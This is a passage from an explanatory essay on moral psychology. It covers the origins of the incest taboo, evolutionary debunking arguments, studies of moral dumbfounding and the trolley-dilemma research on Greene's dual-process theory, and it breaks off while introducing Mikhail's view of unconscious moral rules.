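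Both pairs of researchers found that people felt far worse about sex with a sibling than about sex with a classmate, although they had spent more of their childhood with the classmates, so familiarity can't explain the difference. Lieberman's maternal cue doesn't easily explain it either, because kibbutz babies lived in a children's house and their older siblings seldom saw their mother looking after them. Growing up together probably dampens desire, and the taboo seems to account for much of the remaining aversion. Even together, they don't always prevent sexual contact between siblings. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* reports that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do.

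### From "I do not want this" to "no one may do this"

Aversion to sex with one's own sister is not enough to produce a rule against sibling sex for everyone. The aversion is as personal as disgust at celery, and people who find celery revolting do not usually want to ban it.

In *Does morality have a biological basis?* (2003), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides asked 186 Californian students to rank 19 acts from least to most wrong, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. Among the 112 with a sibling of the opposite sex, those who had lived with that sibling longer tended to condemn incest more harshly (a correlation of 0.29). Years spent living with a sibling of the same sex made no difference, so a traditional upbringing is unlikely to explain the result. Among the 13 students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step- or adoptive siblings, the correlation was 0.61.

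Thirteen people is a tiny sample, and the team's statistical model explained only 11% of the variation in the students' judgments. A later study, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (2016), found the reverse, that years with a same-sex sibling affected moral judgment but years with an opposite-sex sibling did not.

Cofnas describes two differences between the instinct and the taboo that would remain even if the correlation were firm. Bernard Williams pointed out that the instinct concerns people one grew up with, while the taboo concerns siblings. A rule copied from the instinct would forbid sex between childhood housemates and allow it between siblings who grew up apart. Wolf added that the instinct concerns a person's own conduct, but the taboo covers everyone's conduct.

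Neven Sesardic tried to close Williams's gap by suggesting that people misdescribe their aversion. A man feels repelled, looks for a reason, and settles on "she is my sister" because that is a more natural description than "I spent my first years with her". Cofnas objects that "sister" seems natural only because societies already have rules about sisters. But he concedes that childbirth is easy to observe and that early humans could have noticed which children had the same mother, so Sesardic's suggestion seems reasonable.

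Wolf's gap between aversion and moral disapproval is harder to close. Westermarck himself thought that widely shared aversions readily turn into disapproval. Miller and Cushman's finding that people condemn acts they would hate to perform gives him some support. But Cofnas notes that people find plenty of things disgusting without thinking them wrong, such as picking one's nose in private. When Lieberman and Lobel asked people from kibbutzim to rank ten acts, with 1 as the most wrong, sex between siblings averaged 3.76, while sex between classmates averaged 8.86, close to changing one's religion at 9.00. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, also cite earlier work in which people's general tendency to feel disgust did not predict how strongly they condemned an imaginary case of sibling incest, while the harm they expected from it did.

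Lieberman's team suggested that condemning others for incest might be part of the instinct. Our ancestors lived in small bands, and most of the people they could influence were relatives, so by preventing incest they would have protected some of their own genes. This is possible but hard to test.

Cofnas prefers the simpler explanation that people noticed the sickly children. A disabled child could burden a whole band, so everyone had a reason to care whether other people committed incest, and the harm depended on kinship rather than on who had shared a house. William Durham found that 20 of 60 societies mentioned bad effects on offspring. But commoners in Roman Egypt married their siblings for at least 250 years, apparently by preference, although they could have noticed the results as easily as anyone. These marriages are also a problem for Westermarck's theory. In the West, the taboo survived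 even though most scientists denied until the 1960s that inbreeding was dangerous.

Rules about cousins vary even more. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, notes that marriage between first cousins is forbidden in parts of Korea and permitted in Saudi Arabia. In parts of south India a man may marry his mother's brother's daughter but not his mother's sister's daughter. Both cousins are equally close relatives, so neither an instinct against inbreeding nor experience of its effects would produce that rule. The instinct may still make a ban on sibling incest easy to accept, because most people don't want to do what the ban forbids.

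### Darwin on how an instinct becomes a conscience

Twenty years before Westermarck's book, Charles Darwin tried to explain in *The Descent of Man* (1871) how an instinct could come to feel like a duty. He called conscience by far the most important difference between humans and the lower animals, but he thought it had grown out of instincts that other social animals share.

Social animals have lasting instincts to stay with their companions and help them. They also have urges, such as hunger or anger, that are stronger for a while and then fade. An animal that gives in to such an urge may neglect its companions. If its memory is good enough, it will later think back on what it did. By then the urge has gone, but the social instinct remains unsatisfied, so the animal feels regret and resolves to act differently next time. Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire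 a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough.

Darwin's example was the swallow, which sometimes abandons its late chicks when the urge to migrate becomes too strong. He thought that if the mother, once in the south, could picture them dying, she would feel agonies of remorse. In a letter of March 1871, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he gave the example of a pointer dog that dashes after a hare and then regrets it.

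Darwin's social instincts resemble Hume's calm passions, and Darwin explains that they often prevail because they outlast the violent passions. But lasting longer does not give a feeling authority. Hatred can last for years, as Darwin admitted, and a man who spares his enemy may keep regretting it. Darwin could answer that praise and blame, which he thought became powerful once humans had language, strengthen some lasting feelings more than others. Praise and blame would also help to explain the incest taboo, because people blame others as well as themselves.

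Darwin saw that a different social life would have produced a different conscience. If people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Most of us would say that these people were mistaken, and they would say the same of us with equal confidence.

### The evolutionary debunking argument

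Two philosophers turned this worry into an argument in 2006, Sharon Street in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* and Richard Joyce in *The Evolution of Morality*. Their versions differ, but both roughly fit this outline:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced what humans are inclined to value, and through this the moral judgments they make.
2. Selection favoured those inclinations because they helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not the resulting judgments were true.
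3. So if moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks or feels, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our judgments matched them.
4. Nobody should trust beliefs that could be right only by coincidence, unless there is independent evidence for them.
5. There is no independent evidence, because the only evidence available consists of more judgments with the same origin.
6. Therefore, if moral truths are independent of us, we have no good reason to trust our judgments about them.

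Street aimed the argument at moral realists, who believe in such independent truths, and gave them two options. They can say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth. In that case, hoping that our judgments are true is like hoping to reach Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thought this was bad science. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants, and saying that such care really is good does not help explain this. She concluded that realism is false and that moral truths depend on our own attitudes. On her view, many of our judgments can still be true.

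Joyce's conclusion was more sceptical. Suppose a man believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then learns that the belief came from a pill someone slipped him. The belief may well be true, but he should suspend it until he finds evidence. Joyce thought moral beliefs were in the same position.

Cofnas attacks the first premise by pointing to the same two gaps. Street's examples include the judgment that people have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers. Cofnas argues that a parental instinct would make a woman want everyone to favour her children, which is different from thinking that everyone should favour their own. Many societies, including all nomadic foragers, have rules against some kinds of favouritism towards relatives. Street had allowed for a loose fit between instincts and judgments, and claimed only that very different instincts would have led to very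 different judgments. Cofnas thinks even this is unproven, but it is hard to believe that creatures who felt nothing for their young would have arrived at our ideas about parents.

### Whether the argument can be answered

The realist David Enoch accepts that selection favoured survival rather than moral truth. But he argues that survival is usually good, so inclinations that promote it, such as caring for children and cooperating, often lead to true judgments. The match between our evolved judgments and the moral truth would then be no great coincidence. Street's answer to this type of argument is that "survival is good" is one of the judgments in doubt. Realists respond that nobody can check a faculty without relying on it. We test our eyesight, for example, by looking at things. Debunkers think eyesight is different, because we have to mention leopards to explain why seeing them helped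 our ancestors, but we can explain why loving their children helped them without mentioning moral facts.

Other realists think reasoning can correct the moral judgments that natural selection gave us. People worked out calculus with abilities that evolved for simpler tasks, and in the same way they have reasoned their way from concern for relatives to concern for strangers who can never repay them. Street replies that moral reflection only tests some value judgments against others, and if all of them are distorted, making them consistent brings them no nearer the truth. Her reply is strongest if the distortion is thorough. The foragers' rules against favouritism may be a sign that it isn't, though a debunker can say that each forager gains when the others stop favouring their relatives.

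The argument may also undermine too much, since selection shaped our basic beliefs about numbers as well, and few people want to give those up. Joyce answers that these beliefs were useful only because they were true. Someone who runs from three lions, sees two of them give up and decides that it is safe to stop will be killed by the third. Justin Clarke-Doane doubts that this separates arithmetic from morality. The remaining lion kills the runner, he argues, and independent truths about numbers play no more part in the explanation than independent truths about right and wrong.

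Katia Vavova objects that if a general debunking argument makes us set aside all our moral beliefs at once, we no longer have any idea what the moral truth is like, and so have no reason to think that selection led us away from it. Narrower debunking arguments avoid this problem. Suppose one of Lieberman's students learns that living with his sister for eighteen years is part of why he condemns incest so harshly. He has reason to doubt the harshness, because his upbringing has no bearing on whether incest between other people is wrong. But that is a moral assumption, which the general argument does not allow him to make. Street and Joyce can reply that they don't need it, since it is bad enough if our beliefs could be right only by luck. This reply has some force against a realist who thinks that moral truth has nothing to do with human needs or feelings, but it doesn't help the student decide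 which of his judgments to give up.

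## Intuition: condemning an act without finding a reason

The student who condemns incest more harshly because he grew up with his sister would be unlikely to give that as his reason. If asked, he would probably mention sickly children or damage to the family. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) used a story that rules out both answers.

Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on a trip to France, decide that it would be fun to have sex. She is already on the pill, and he also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

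The researchers interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. The interviewer asked each student whether what the siblings did was OK, then played devil's advocate with anyone who said no. He mainly replied that nobody was harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. The share of students who approved rose from 20% to 32% by the end, a change of about four people. Many of the others ran out of reasons but still insisted that the act was wrong.

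The team called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". At the end, 68% of the students still disapproved, but some of them may have had reasons left, so at most 68% were dumbfounded.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes four other tasks. Students judged a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife, and a woman who eats flesh from a corpse. The interviewer also invited them to drink juice after he had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls. The researchers expected students to reason calmly about the theft and to be speechless about the rest. Students did say things like "it's just wrong" least often about the theft, and significantly more often about the incest.

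*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes by Stephen Butterfill, describes a follow-up in which half the participants also had to do a distracting task. More of the distracted participants were dumbfounded, but their verdicts were the same. If they had reasoned their way to their verdicts, the distraction should probably have changed some of those verdicts. It may just have made their reasons harder to put into words.

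### Six links between intuition and reasoning

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) builds a theory, the social intuitionist model, around such findings. The model has six links, which are easiest to follow with two people, say Anna and her friend Ben.

1. Anna hears about Julie and Mark, feels a flash of revulsion, and at once judges that they did wrong. Haidt calls this the intuitive judgment link.
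2. Someone asks her why, and she searches for arguments to support the verdict she has already reached (post hoc reasoning).
3. She tells Ben that the siblings have put their family at risk (reasoned persuasion). If this convinces him, Haidt thinks, it does so by giving him a new intuition, perhaps because he pictures his own family, and not by the force of its logic.
4. Ben may also come to share her view just because she is his friend, without hearing any argument (social persuasion).
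5. Anna may reason her way, alone, to a conclusion that overrides her intuition, for example that what two adults do in private is their own business (reasoned judgment).
6. She may imagine herself in Julie's place and have a new intuition that conflicts with the old one. She then goes with the stronger of the two, or uses a principle to choose between them (private reflection).

Haidt allowed two routes by which people's private reasoning can change their own moral judgments, and he accepted that in one of them, reasoned judgment, reason does not merely serve the passions. But he thought both routes were rare, and that moral reasoning mostly changes other people's minds. People override their own intuition mainly when it is weak and they have attention to spare. If it is strong, they may state the reasoned conclusion while still feeling the old revulsion.

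He meant this only as a description of how people judge. He cited evidence that following moral intuitions often has bad and even disastrous results in public policy and public health, and he hoped that understanding these intuitions better would help people avoid such mistakes.

### Haidt's four arguments

Haidt's first argument is that intuition is fast and pervasive. People start to evaluate words, faces and photographs within a quarter of a second, and they form almost the same impression of someone from five seconds of behaviour as from much longer observation. It would be odd if moral judgment were an exception. This shows only that intuition could produce most moral judgments.

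He also argued that people reason like lawyers defending a client. When students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research on both sides, they accepted the evidence for their own view and criticized the evidence against it. However, *Moral judgment as information processing* notes that the vast majority of findings about such motivated reasoning concern people's judgments of themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. Anna has less to gain from misjudging two strangers in France. The review accepts that moral convictions can bias later reasoning even when people have nothing at stake.

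Third, people invent explanations for what they do. In a 1966 experiment, researchers gave volunteers a dummy pill, told them it would cause the same symptoms as an electric shock, and then gave them shocks. These volunteers put up with four times as much shock as people without the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter said they had thought of this. One of the others suggested that building radios as a teenager had made shocks easier to bear. Haidt inferred that people explain their moral judgments in the same way, by picking a plausible reason from those their culture supplies. But the volunteers went wrong because they could not observe the real cause, and the dispute is over whether people can observe the causes of their moral judgments.

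The last argument is that moral conduct follows emotion more closely than reasoning. Besides psychopaths, Haidt cited patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose. These patients know the moral rules and can solve logic problems, but they feel little and make disastrous decisions in their own lives. This is good evidence that emotion guides action, but it fits poorly with the claim that emotion produces moral judgment, because Haidt also reported that these patients solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. If moral judgments came from flashes of feeling, people who feel little should have trouble with those dilemmas.

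### Whether anyone believed the story

Royzman and colleagues suspected that readers never accepted that the incest was harmless. They gave the story to 24 students and asked how believable they found parts of it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83), but much less believable that they would never have sex again (37), that their relationship would not suffer (25), or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20). Nobody had asked these students whether the act was wrong, so they had no stated verdict to defend, though they may have reached one privately.

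The philosopher Daniel Jacobson had made a similar point in *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012). He called the contraception a red herring, because the obvious danger is that the siblings will do irreparable harm to their relationship. Royzman and colleagues report that he also argued that people could condemn the act from almost any standpoint in Western moral philosophy. A deontologist can say that it breaks a duty between siblings. Someone who judges by character can call it reckless to gamble with a sister's trust for one night's fun. A rule utilitarian judges acts by the rules that would do most good if people generally followed them. On that basis, they can defend a strict ban because families are better off with one, even if a particular couple comes to no harm. The interviewer's reply that no harm was done doesn't answer any of these objections.

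The siblings also took a risk. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he might have killed someone. In 2019, researchers tested whether the risk of harm also explains why people condemn Julie and Mark. They made the pair first cousins so that fewer people would give the harshest rating. Readers who thought harm more likely tended to rate the act as more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64. Some people then read about three ways the act could have caused harm: the contraception could have failed, the relationship could have suffered, or their family could have found out. Others read about three trivial ways the story could have gone differently, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the act's wrongness 5.04 on average, and the second group rated it 4.57.

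So thinking about risk makes people condemn the act more, and the story does not rule out risk as a reason to condemn it. But the effect is small, and people who had read only about Switzerland still condemned the act on average. Risk may be one of several causes of their verdict.

### Talking people out of their reasons

If the students had reasons, it is strange that they gave them up. Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could choose reasons from a list, such as that the siblings would suffer emotionally or could have suffered, and could add their own. They could also choose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then went through the precautions in the story and told the students it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur.

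Nobody who heard this changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement about having no strong reason, and so declared themselves dumbfounded, two of them before the interviewer's speech and thirteen after it. But when the researchers then asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said they could not. Ten had also said that incest breaks a moral rule or is wrong in itself, a reason that doesn't depend on harm. Seven of those ten still went on to say that they had no strong reason.

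The team pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, and all of them agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. This is believable, because a student who keeps bringing up harm after the interviewer has ruled it out looks slow or rude. The interview seems to have changed what people were willing to say much more than what they thought.

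A defender of Haidt can object that "no strong reason" is a weaker admission than "no reason", so some people may have agreed with the statement whom the original interviewers would not have counted. A more serious objection is that the verdict may have come before the belief in harm. Haidt had raised this possibility about abortion, whose opponents tend to believe that life begins at conception but may believe this because they oppose abortion. Students may likewise have expected Julie and Mark to suffer because they had already condemned them.

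Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened. They reply that someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever the expectation came from. This is a good answer to the claim that these students were dumbfounded, but not to Haidt's larger claim about what causes moral judgments, because people can form a sincere belief after they have made the judgment.

### How many people are really dumbfounded

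To find people who had no reason to condemn the siblings, the same team surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. In the first survey, 68% condemned the siblings. Four weeks later, the students said whether they could believe that the act had done no harm, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun can be wrong if nobody gets hurt. Only 14 accepted both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong, which left them no reason to condemn it. Four of these 14 had condemned it anyway.

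The researchers interviewed all four. One withdrew her condemnation and another gave up her principle. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last man kept both his principle and his verdict, and could not or would not reconcile them. So one person in 53, or about 2%, was dumbfounded.

Butterfill is not persuaded, because the original researchers had predicted more dumbfounding over harmless taboos than over stories that involve harm, and Royzman's team did not test this comparison. The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues object to the screening. People readily endorse a reason that a researcher offers them, so their endorsement does not show that the reason influenced their judgment. McHugh estimates that half of the exclusions under Royzman's criteria were mistaken, compared with less than 10% under his own stricter criteria. Under McHugh's criteria,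 the incest story dumbfounded between 17% and 19% of people.

In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues then looked for dumbfounding outside the West. After three counterarguments, participants had to say there was nothing wrong with the act, it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounding. They excluded statements such as "it's just wrong" because Royzman's team had argued that these can express a principle. The table gives the share of each sample who said they couldn't think of a reason.

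| Story | Chinese (42 people) | Indian (181) | Mixed, mostly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex between siblings | 17% | 18% | Not used |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 31% | 24% | Not used |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Stealing a drug for a dying wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Eating the family dog after a car has killed it | Not used | Not used | 16% |
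| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | Not used | Not used | 9% |
| Dumbfounded at least once | 50% | 49% | 39% |

The participants were students, graduates or people whom students had recruited, so they may not be typical of their countries. To avoid giving offence, the researchers did not use the incest and cannibalism stories with the mixed sample. Even so, dumbfounding looks real and fairly widespread, though only a minority of people show it in response to any one story.

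The bridge results are a problem for the usual interpretation, proposed by Haidt and his colleagues, that people ran out of reasons because the taboo stories involved no harm. In the Chinese and Indian samples, responses to the taboo stories did not differ significantly from responses to the other two, and the Indian participants were dumbfounded more often by the bridge than by the incest. Anyone who condemns pushing a man off a bridge has an obvious reason, which is that the fall kills him. Participants who said they couldn't think of a reason may have meant that they had no reply to the argument that five lives outweigh one. Some of those who said the same about Julie and Mark may also have had a reason but no answer to the counterarguments.

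### What a failure to answer shows

*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* gives the inference that made the story famous: if people can't articulate valid reasons for their condemnation, perhaps reasoning never produced it. But people can have good reasons that they struggle to state, like the experienced nurse who saw at a glance that the premature baby was ill. It can also be reasonable to keep a belief after losing an argument. Most people can't find the flaw in Zeno's proof that nothing moves, but they are right to keep believing that things move.

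Haidt's own theory makes the inference harder to defend. He holds that people have little access to the causes of their judgments and make up reasons afterwards. If so, asking students for their reasons is a poor way to discover those causes, whether they name several or none. Haidt can fairly reply that he defines reasoning as a process with at least some conscious steps, so a person who has just reasoned should be able to report some of them. Dumbfounding does therefore count against the idea that the students reached their verdicts by reasoning consciously when they heard the story, but not against the broader kind of rationalism, on which moral judgment is sensitive to reasons whether or not the person can state them.

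People may also be dumbfounded because they learned a judgment without practice in defending it. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh's team proposes that people learn what is wrong much as they learn other categories, by repeatedly treating things as members of them. They argue about theft and so learn reasons for and against it, but when incest comes up, they call it wrong, perhaps with a show of disgust, and change the subject. In January 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject, without debate, a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults.

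### Intuitions that began as reasoning

The psychologist Cordelia Fine thinks Haidt also overlooked what reasoning does before an intuition appears. Her paper *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* (2006) relies mainly on research into stereotypes, because Haidt had used automatic stereotyping as an example of intuitive judgment.

Some of this research shows that people can stop an automatic reaction before it becomes a judgment. In one experiment, students listened to an elderly woman describe herself while they switched off a light bulb whenever it came on. Those who expected to work with her for a cash prize rated her less stereotypically than the others did and were slower to switch off the bulb, which suggests that thinking about her used up some of their attention. Other experiments found that people who wanted to be accurate could resist a biased first impression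 only if they had attention to spare. Haidt could classify all this as reasoned judgment, so the disagreement is about how often it happens. Fine notes that over 90% of people report a gap between how they would respond to members of stereotyped groups and how they think they should. Noticing such a gap is at least a start on questioning one's intuitions, even if the gap remains.

Her more original argument is that reasoning can become automatic with practice. A person who keeps correcting a prejudiced reaction may eventually stop having it, and the fair response then comes to mind as quickly as any other intuition. In one study, unprejudiced people rated jokes, some of them racist, while doing another task. Those who admitted to a gap between their reactions and their principles liked the racist jokes better when the other task was very distracting. Those who reported no gap disliked the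 racist jokes just as much either way, so their dislike seems to have taken no effort. The study doesn't show whether they had trained themselves out of the prejudice or never had it.

Experiments by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues provide more direct evidence that conscious thought can change automatic reactions. People resolved not to judge the elderly, women or homeless people by stereotypes, and when they later encountered members of these groups, the usual stereotypes did not come to mind. Making a resolution is different from reasoning, and someone could resolve just as firmly to think the worst of homeless people. But if one conscious decision can change what comes to mind automatically, years of thinking about fairness presumably can too.

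Fine's argument fits some intuitions better than others. Few people can have reasoned their way to condemning incest, since they learn the taboo as children and may already feel the aversion. The argument fits much better for someone who has thought for years about how she treats strangers of another race. If an interviewer asked her about a racist joke, she might say at once that it was wrong and then struggle to explain why, as Haidt's students did with Julie and Mark. A researcher would need to have followed her through those years to find out whether reasoning had produced her verdict.

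## Fast and slow judgment: the trolley dilemmas

Some people in McHugh's samples condemned pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley but couldn't think of a reason for their judgment. That story is one of a pair that psychologists have used in hundreds of experiments.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. If she pushes him off, he will die but his body will stop the trolley. She is too light to stop it by jumping. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced a version of the first case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the second in 1976.

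Most people accept pulling the lever and far fewer accept pushing the man. In an internet survey that Marc Hauser and his colleagues published in 2007, the figures were 85% and 12%. A later survey of 70,000 people in 42 countries found more support for pushing, at 51%, but this was still lower than the 81% who accepted pulling the lever.

Both acts kill one person and save five, so anyone who judges only by the number of deaths should give the same verdict on both. The oldest explanation for treating them differently is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of doing good but forbids harm as a means to it. If the person on the side track jumped clear, the five would still live and the bystander would be delighted. Pushing the large man saves the five only if his body lands on the track, so her plan would fail if he clung to the railing.

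### Greene's theory and the early evidence

According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a fast, automatic alarm, and most people heed it. The thought of pulling a lever sets off little or no alarm, so people count the deaths and conclude that five are worse than one. Some people reason the same way in the footbridge case, but they have to override the alarm first, which takes time and attention. Greene later compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings for familiar scenes and a manual mode for unusual ones.

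If he is right, brain regions that handle emotion should respond more to cases like the footbridge, and regions that handle effortful control should respond more when someone approves of pushing. Hurrying people, or distracting them with another task, should make consequentialist verdicts slower or rarer without affecting deontological ones.

In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) scanned two groups of nine people as they answered 60 dilemmas. They called a moral dilemma "personal" if it involved serious bodily harm to a particular person that did not come from deflecting an existing threat. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in regions linked to working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time. People who approved of a personal harm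 took nearly seven seconds to answer, compared with about five for people who disapproved, as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction.

Both results are weaker than they look. The "emotional" regions also respond when people remember their own past or imagine what others are thinking, and a story about pushing someone may simply prompt more remembering or imagining. The difference in response time came from the choice of stories. Nearly everyone quickly said no to some of the personal dilemmas, such as whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building. When McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 without the stories in which almost nobody approved of the action, the difference disappeared.

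In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004) studied harder cases. In one, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a parent must either smother a crying baby or let the soldiers find and kill everyone, the baby included. Such cases engaged the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, regions associated with abstract reasoning and control.

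Brain scans show only that activity accompanies a judgment. In 2008 Greene's team published an experiment with 82 students that tested whether controlled thinking helps cause consequentialist verdicts. Some had to watch a stream of digits while they read and answered the dilemmas, pressing a button whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task slowed consequentialist verdicts by about three-quarters of a second, but not deontological ones. The students gave about as many consequentialist verdicts with the task as without it. Perhaps those inclined to compare the number of lives took longer but still finished.

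Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from patients with brain damage. Haidt had reported that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who feel little emotion, judge hypothetical dilemmas normally. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and his colleagues tested six such patients and found an exception. The patients gave ordinary answers to most of the stories, but were much more willing than other people to approve of smothering the baby or pushing the man. Six patients is a very small sample, though the result is what Greene would expect if the alarm had stopped working.

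### What happens when people think more or less

Many laboratories have since varied how much people can think before they judge, with conflicting results. Suter and Hertwig found in 2011 that time pressure made consequentialist answers rarer, while Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo found in 2020 that extreme time pressure made them more common. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), by Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, reports that neither time pressure nor a distracting task affected how more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged trolley-type dilemmas.

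In 2024 Rehren pooled 68 such experiments from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. Some experiments distracted people, tired them out or hurried them. Others made them wait, told them to think carefully, or gave them puzzles meant to put them in a reflective mood. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), and just missed statistical significance. It was no larger for personal dilemmas on which people disagree, which Greene's team had recommended as the proper test.

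There were also signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers had probably left small studies with unwelcome results unpublished. One standard correction brought the average to −0.02, and another, which tends to overcorrect, brought it to −0.11.

Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive deontology?*, gathered a larger set of 731 effects from 139 studies and did find a significant result. The odds of a deontological judgment were 1.18 times as high when people relied on intuition. If half of a group would give the deontological answer after reflection, about 54% would give it without reflecting.

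The two reviews disagree less than their main conclusions suggest. Fahrenwaldt's odds ratio of 1.18 converts to roughly 0.09 standard deviations, well inside Rehren's interval. Fahrenwaldt's team had more data and so could tell a very small effect from none. A defender of Greene can argue that the methods are weak, since people told to think carefully may not do so. That is possible, but experiments that combined several methods should then have produced a stronger effect. In Rehren's data, they produced a slight effect in the wrong direction. The amount of deliberation seems unlikely to explain much of the gap between 85% and 12%.

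### Sensing both sides at once

In the simplest form of Greene's account, the emotional reaction comes first and the arithmetic comes later, if at all. Someone who quickly refuses to push the man should therefore not be influenced by the five lives. Michał Białek and Wim De Neys tested this by adding reversed dilemmas, in which the bystander would have to kill five people to save one. Duty and arithmetic both forbid that. If people who refuse to kill one to save five never consider the numbers, they should be just as quick and confident in an ordinary dilemma as in a reversed one. But they were slower and less confident in the ordinary dilemmas.

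The participants might still have deliberated briefly about the numbers. So Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, asked people to remember a complicated pattern of dots while they answered, which should have hampered deliberate thinking. Remembering the pattern did not change the drop in confidence. Białek and De Neys concluded that both the reluctance to kill and the pull of the greater good are intuitive, and that the conflict people feel is between two intuitions.

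The conclusion fits the data, but people can notice that five is more than one without feeling that they ought to kill. They could lose confidence merely because the question looks less silly than its reversed version.

In 2019, Bago and De Neys asked people for two answers, one under time pressure with a distracting task, then another with neither. In the vast majority of cases where the second answer was consequentialist, the first had been too. Bertram Gawronski's team had found in 2017 that distraction made people more reluctant to act at all, but no less sensitive to consequences. This would explain why distracted people sometimes look more deontological, because in the usual dilemmas the deontological answer is to do nothing.

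*Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, another set of Butterfill's lecture notes, explains that these two findings conflict. If distraction makes inaction more attractive, the hurried first answers in Bago and De Neys's experiment should have been less consequentialist than the later ones. Butterfill still expects some version of a two-process theory to turn out true, but he doesn't think anyone knows that the slow process favours consequentialist answers.

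### Close calls about wrongs and about sizes

People take longer over any choice between options that seem nearly equal, so a slow answer need not come from a slow system. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) compared moral choices with choices about size. They showed 53 students in Zurich pairs of pictures of scenes such as robbery, domestic abuse and sport. In some blocks the students chose the picture with the more serious moral violation, and in others the picture that covered more of its grey background. Both tasks used the same set of pictures, all of which each student had rated beforehand, so the researchers knew how close each choice was.

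One mathematical model fitted both kinds of choice. It assumes that evidence for one option over the other builds up gradually, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The average speed of the build-up is

δ = kE

where E is the difference between the two pictures in wrongness or in size, and k measures how efficiently the person uses the evidence. When E is small, the evidence builds slowly, so answers come later and are more often wrong. Students who were efficient at one kind of choice tended to be efficient at the other (a correlation of 0.45), and those who were cautious in one tended to be cautious in the other (0.54).

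When moral choices were harder because the options were closer, activity rose in the dorsolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and in the back part of the right temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear that helps people work out what others are thinking. Closer choices about size involved other regions, and a neighbouring part of the same junction became less active. No region responded significantly to both kinds of difficulty.

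Zhu's team take this as support for the idea that social life gave humans special circuits for moral choice. But the circuits may be for understanding people in general. Unlike estimating an area, deciding which of two robberies is worse requires working out who is doing what to whom. The team deliberately avoided using a social task as the comparison, such as judging the gender of faces, because it might also have prompted moral thoughts.

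The study weakens two of the inferences behind Greene's theory. It doesn't test the theory directly, because nobody had to choose between a duty and a better outcome. But a single process produced both quick and slow moral answers, depending on how close the options were. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, whose activity in 2004 looked like reason overriding an alarm, also became more active when the options were close, even though there was no prohibition to override.

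### Unconscious rules

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, doubts that an emotional alarm comes first. He argues that people have to understand a plan as a killing before it can alarm them, and the story never describes it as one. He and Hauser compare moral judgment to grammar. English speakers know at once that "the the dog barked" is wrong, but few can state the rule.

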